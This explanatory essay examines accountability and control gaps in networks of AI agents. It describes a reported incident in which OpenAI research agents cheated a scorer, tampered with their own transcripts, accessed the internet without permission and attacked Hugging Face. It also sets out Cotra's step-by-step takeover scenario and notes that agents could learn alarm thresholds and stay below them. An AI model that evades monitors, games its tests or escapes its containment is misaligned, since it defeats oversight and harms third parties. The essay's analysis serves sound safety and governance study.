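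The last step has the best support, because Vaid's experiments on cheating showed that tests of single agents can miss what a team will do. The first two steps fit the Hugging Face attack less well, because almost all the agents were copies of one model. A network can therefore surprise its developer even if it isn't a patchwork of specialists. Even if single models become general first, developers will still need to test how they behave together.

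The paper proposes four layers of protection, in the hope that when one fails another will hold.

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market rules | Monitored channels to the outside world, automatic pauses, fees for harmful side effects, deposits that a misbehaving agent loses | Every useful channel to the outside is also a possible way out |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, and a reliable way to stop an agent along with any tasks it has passed on | Work may continue in agents that nobody has linked to the first |
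| Monitoring | Searches for tightly connected groups of agents or sudden jumps in ability, with independent people able to intervene | Agents may learn a fixed alarm threshold and stay just below it, so some thresholds have to be secret |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards | Whoever captures the central controls could disable or misuse them |

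The fees work like a pollution tax. An agent that fills a shared database with copies of existing material makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. An agent would therefore pay a high fee to submit text that is 95% redundant and little to add something new and verifiable.

The paper suggests that a network might be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because overseers can watch messages between agents more easily than reasoning inside a model. This is true only if the agents use the channels people are watching, and OpenAI's agents did not. The market rules also need someone to enforce them, and nobody has that authority on the open internet.

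### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the break-in's investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion, which she stressed was her own. In late August she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the known cheating of six months earlier. Back then, a typical case was a single agent editing the tests it was supposed to pass. Now more than a thousand agents had worked together for days on deceiving a scorer. She feared that another jump of the same size could lead to the following sequence:

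1. Agents set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She thought they would probably be able to do this within six months.
2. They compromise the systems meant to detect them.
3. The company goes on training stronger models, and the hidden agents recruit these too.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work, including the development of new AI, until the agents effectively run it.
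5. Governments and armies have come to depend on the same systems, so the agents can seize power.

The incident offers some support for the first two steps. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three hidden networks that formed one after another at OpenAI over three months, while staff remained largely unaware of their extent. The third took over part of OpenAI's systems. The agents also tampered with their own transcripts, but this is limited evidence of the second step because they meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

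There is no comparable evidence for the later steps, and all five have to happen. If each had a 70% chance once the one before it had happened, the whole sequence would have a 17% chance. At 90% each, it would be 59%. These figures are invented, but they show why "halfway" should not be read as a 50% probability. The agents' known aims also fit the later steps poorly. Most of the agents were trying to pass a test, which would give them little reason to run a company for years. Cotra answers that future agents may have more ambitious aims and hide them better, so the next warning might be much less visible.

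She told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments was a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives would be much more capable in six months. She wants research into how to train models that have no inclination to cheat, along with rules that apply to every company.

### Failures of management and engineering

Outside observers described the break-in as the first real case of AI escaping human control, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Others think this language lets OpenAI off too lightly. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. They describe 64 days of poor decisions by people:

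- **26 May:** an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but shut nothing down.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its tests two days after learning that agents had gained administrator access to the package store.
- **20 July:** it confirmed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.
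- **23 July:** it shut down the research models.
- **29 July:** it found one last version still running.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Higgins (2026) says in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, and blames commentators for repeating the industry's stories about how powerful its products are.

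This chronology makes a strong case for holding OpenAI accountable, but it is weaker evidence that the company was in control. OpenAI could have stopped the tests in May or June, so it can be blamed for what followed even if it was not in control at the time. In July, after it knew what the research models had done, it took three days to shut them down and another six to find the last one.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who typically rated developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. They typically rated the people most exposed to harm as much less responsible, and the study notes that these people lack the power to reduce the risks. The ratings suggest that someone should be accountable for AI, but they don't give victims a way to hold anyone to account.

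### AI as a tool people can control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of. They expect its effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did. They also expect people and organisations to remain in charge, with controlling AI making up a growing share of human work.

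In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations can change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they asked agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

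Agents that are hacking find out at once whether a stolen password works. They would get much less reliable feedback from secretly running a company for months. On this view, the early steps in Cotra's sequence could arrive soon and the later ones much later, if at all.

Slow adoption offers less protection against agents that escape. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. The same is true of escaped agents, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was not using them. For such risks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence. Hospitals and power grids, for example, could use AI to find their own security flaws before attackers do. The hospital waiting for its delivery could keep a few days' spare supplies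 and a contract with a second carrier, which would help the hospital no matter who was to blame.

But resilience depends on competent institutions. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan blame the lack of investment in resilience on a US government that has become bad at ordinary policymaking. If loss of control is a failure of institutions, as these critics say, then weak institutions are a reason to worry about it. People still choose what to deploy, but Critch describes a situation in which every company makes that choice under pressure and would prefer that all of them chose differently.

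### Meaningful human control

An off switch is a crude measure of control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding one, prompted largely by the debate over autonomous weapons. They said that people have meaningful human control over a system if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
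- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that they are morally responsible for what it does.

Human approval of every action is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the tracking condition. Suppose a dispatcher approves each of the carrier's loads but sees only the number of pallets. The system fails the condition because it cannot respond to the fact that some pallets hold medical supplies. If the carrier instead programs the agent to protect medical deliveries, the system may meet the condition even when nobody is watching.

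OpenAI's agents clearly failed the tracking condition, because messages from other agents influenced them more than the limits of their task did. The tracing condition is harder to judge. Some staff knew that agents had misused the package store, but it is not clear that any one person understood what hundreds of agents might do with it.

A network can also fail the tracking condition even when each of its agents meets it. Each shop's agent might respond perfectly to its shop's wish for quick delivery, but the combined result would respond to nobody's reasons, since no shop wanted the hospital to go without. Somebody therefore has to apply both conditions to the network as a whole, which is difficult if no person is responsible for all of it.

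Meaningful human control also does not guarantee accountability. The tracing condition requires that a suitable person exists, but not that a victim can find them. An anonymous owner on Moltbook might understand an agent thoroughly and direct it carefully, yet never have to explain the agent's actions to anyone.

### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that philosophers had been worrying about the wrong gap, because autonomous machines do not create responsibility gaps. In their view, some of the harms these machines cause are no one's fault, so no blame is missing. For the rest, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for what they did beforehand.

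They think the real problem is a control gap. A person normally controls their actions by recognising reasons and acting on them, which philosophers call guidance control. A machine has only causal control, meaning it makes things happen. Its makers should build it to imitate guidance control well enough to keep its risks morally acceptable, and there is a control gap if they don't.

Suppose the acceptable limit is one wrongly dropped medical delivery in 10,000. An agent that wrongly drops one in 1,000 has a control gap from its first day, even if no patient has suffered yet, and whoever released it bears some responsibility. If the agent stays within the limit and the hospital still loses a delivery, nobody may be to blame.

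This way of speaking is useful because a company or regulator can look for a control gap before anyone is hurt. It also discourages people from treating an agent's independence as an excuse. But it doesn't settle who should compensate the hospital for harm that is no one's fault, or who decides what risk is acceptable. In a network with several owners, testers may find that every agent stays within its limit while the agents together exceed it.

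A control gap also differs from loss of control. Nobody can stop an airbag once it starts inflating, but an airbag that opens only in serious crashes has no control gap. An agent with a working off switch can still have a control gap if it does too much damage before anybody presses the switch.

### Clear ownership, uncertain control

Accountability and control can come apart in both directions.

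| Network | Can people identify who should answer? | Can people direct, correct or stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Yes, once someone had traced them to the company | They could not direct them for several days, and stopped them late |
| Moltbook | Often not, because nobody could verify who wrote a post | Yes, by shutting down the site |
| The carrier's scheduling agent | Yes | Yes, if someone is watching and has the authority to act |
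| Critch and Russell's production web | No single party | No, at least not without enormous harm |

OpenAI's loss of control was temporary and partial. It could have stopped its agents at any point, but for much of that time it did not know it needed to. Hugging Face, which had no authority over the agents, ended the break-in by locking them out. The inquiry and the lawsuit were possible because the agents had one clear owner, but this did not prevent the attack.

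On Moltbook the situation was almost the reverse. Shutting down the site stopped the conversation across the whole forum, although the agents could still run on thousands of private computers. However, people often could not find out who had started the conversation.

An accountability gap is therefore poor evidence of a loss of control, and vice versa. Victims may find no one to sue even when the AI agents involved are still under human control, and a company that readily accepts blame for one incident may still be unable to prevent another.

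### How one gap leads to the other

An accountability gap can weaken control by making safety unprofitable. Suppose that monitoring a network costs £1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a £50 million harm from 10% to 5%. Monitoring is worthwhile because it prevents an expected £2.5 million of harm a year. But if the company expects to pay for only a fifth of any harm it causes, monitoring saves it just £500,000 a year, which is half of what it spends.

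Liability corrects this only when a victim can prove a loss. In Critch's story, automated companies sell goods so cheaply that nobody can make a legal case against them, because competition law judges companies largely by whether consumers benefit. Liability can also backfire if courts punish companies mainly for ignoring warnings, because some companies will then prefer not to look for any.

Late detection connects the two gaps more directly. During the break-in, the company that detected the activity did not know whom to contact, and the company that could shut the agents down did not know they had triggered an alert. A reliable identifier might have saved several days, although OpenAI had also failed to act on alerts from its own systems.

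Using more agents as monitors does not necessarily solve this. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar agents all make the same mistake, their agreement can look like confirmation. If three monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same action in one case in a thousand. If they are copies that always fail together, all three will miss it in one case in ten.

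Dependence is the most lasting connection between accountability gaps and loss of control. Critch and Russell compare it to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and so have to protect the trees. When the carrier first uses a scheduling agent, the hospital can insist on speaking to a person. Once every carrier has dismissed its dispatchers, a regulator could still order the agents to stop, but hospitals across the country would then run out of supplies. The companies would know that the regulator was unlikely to give that order, so its other threats would lose force too. Nobody depended on Moltbook in this way, which is one reason its accountability gap did so little damage.

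Loss of control can create an accountability gap as well, because agents that escape their containers may alter or delete the records investigators need. It can also give a valid excuse to a company that never chose to deal with the agents and could not have kept them out.

### What the word "automated" changes

If Radanliev was right that Moltbook was automated coordination, its agents were unlikely to be making plans of their own. That makes the kind of takeover Cotra describes less likely, since it requires agents that form plans and keep to them for a long time. It lowers the other risks much less, because they don't require such agents. In the production web, every company could be following an objective that a person wrote down, and the trading programs in the flash crash only followed their rules.

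Automated systems are often easier to correct because someone can read the rule and change it. A five-second trading pause helped end the flash crash, but someone had built that safeguard beforehand, and traders could tolerate the wait. A carrier may be able to rewrite its rule easily, but the change may be very expensive if hundreds of companies have arranged their warehouses, staff and contracts around the old one.
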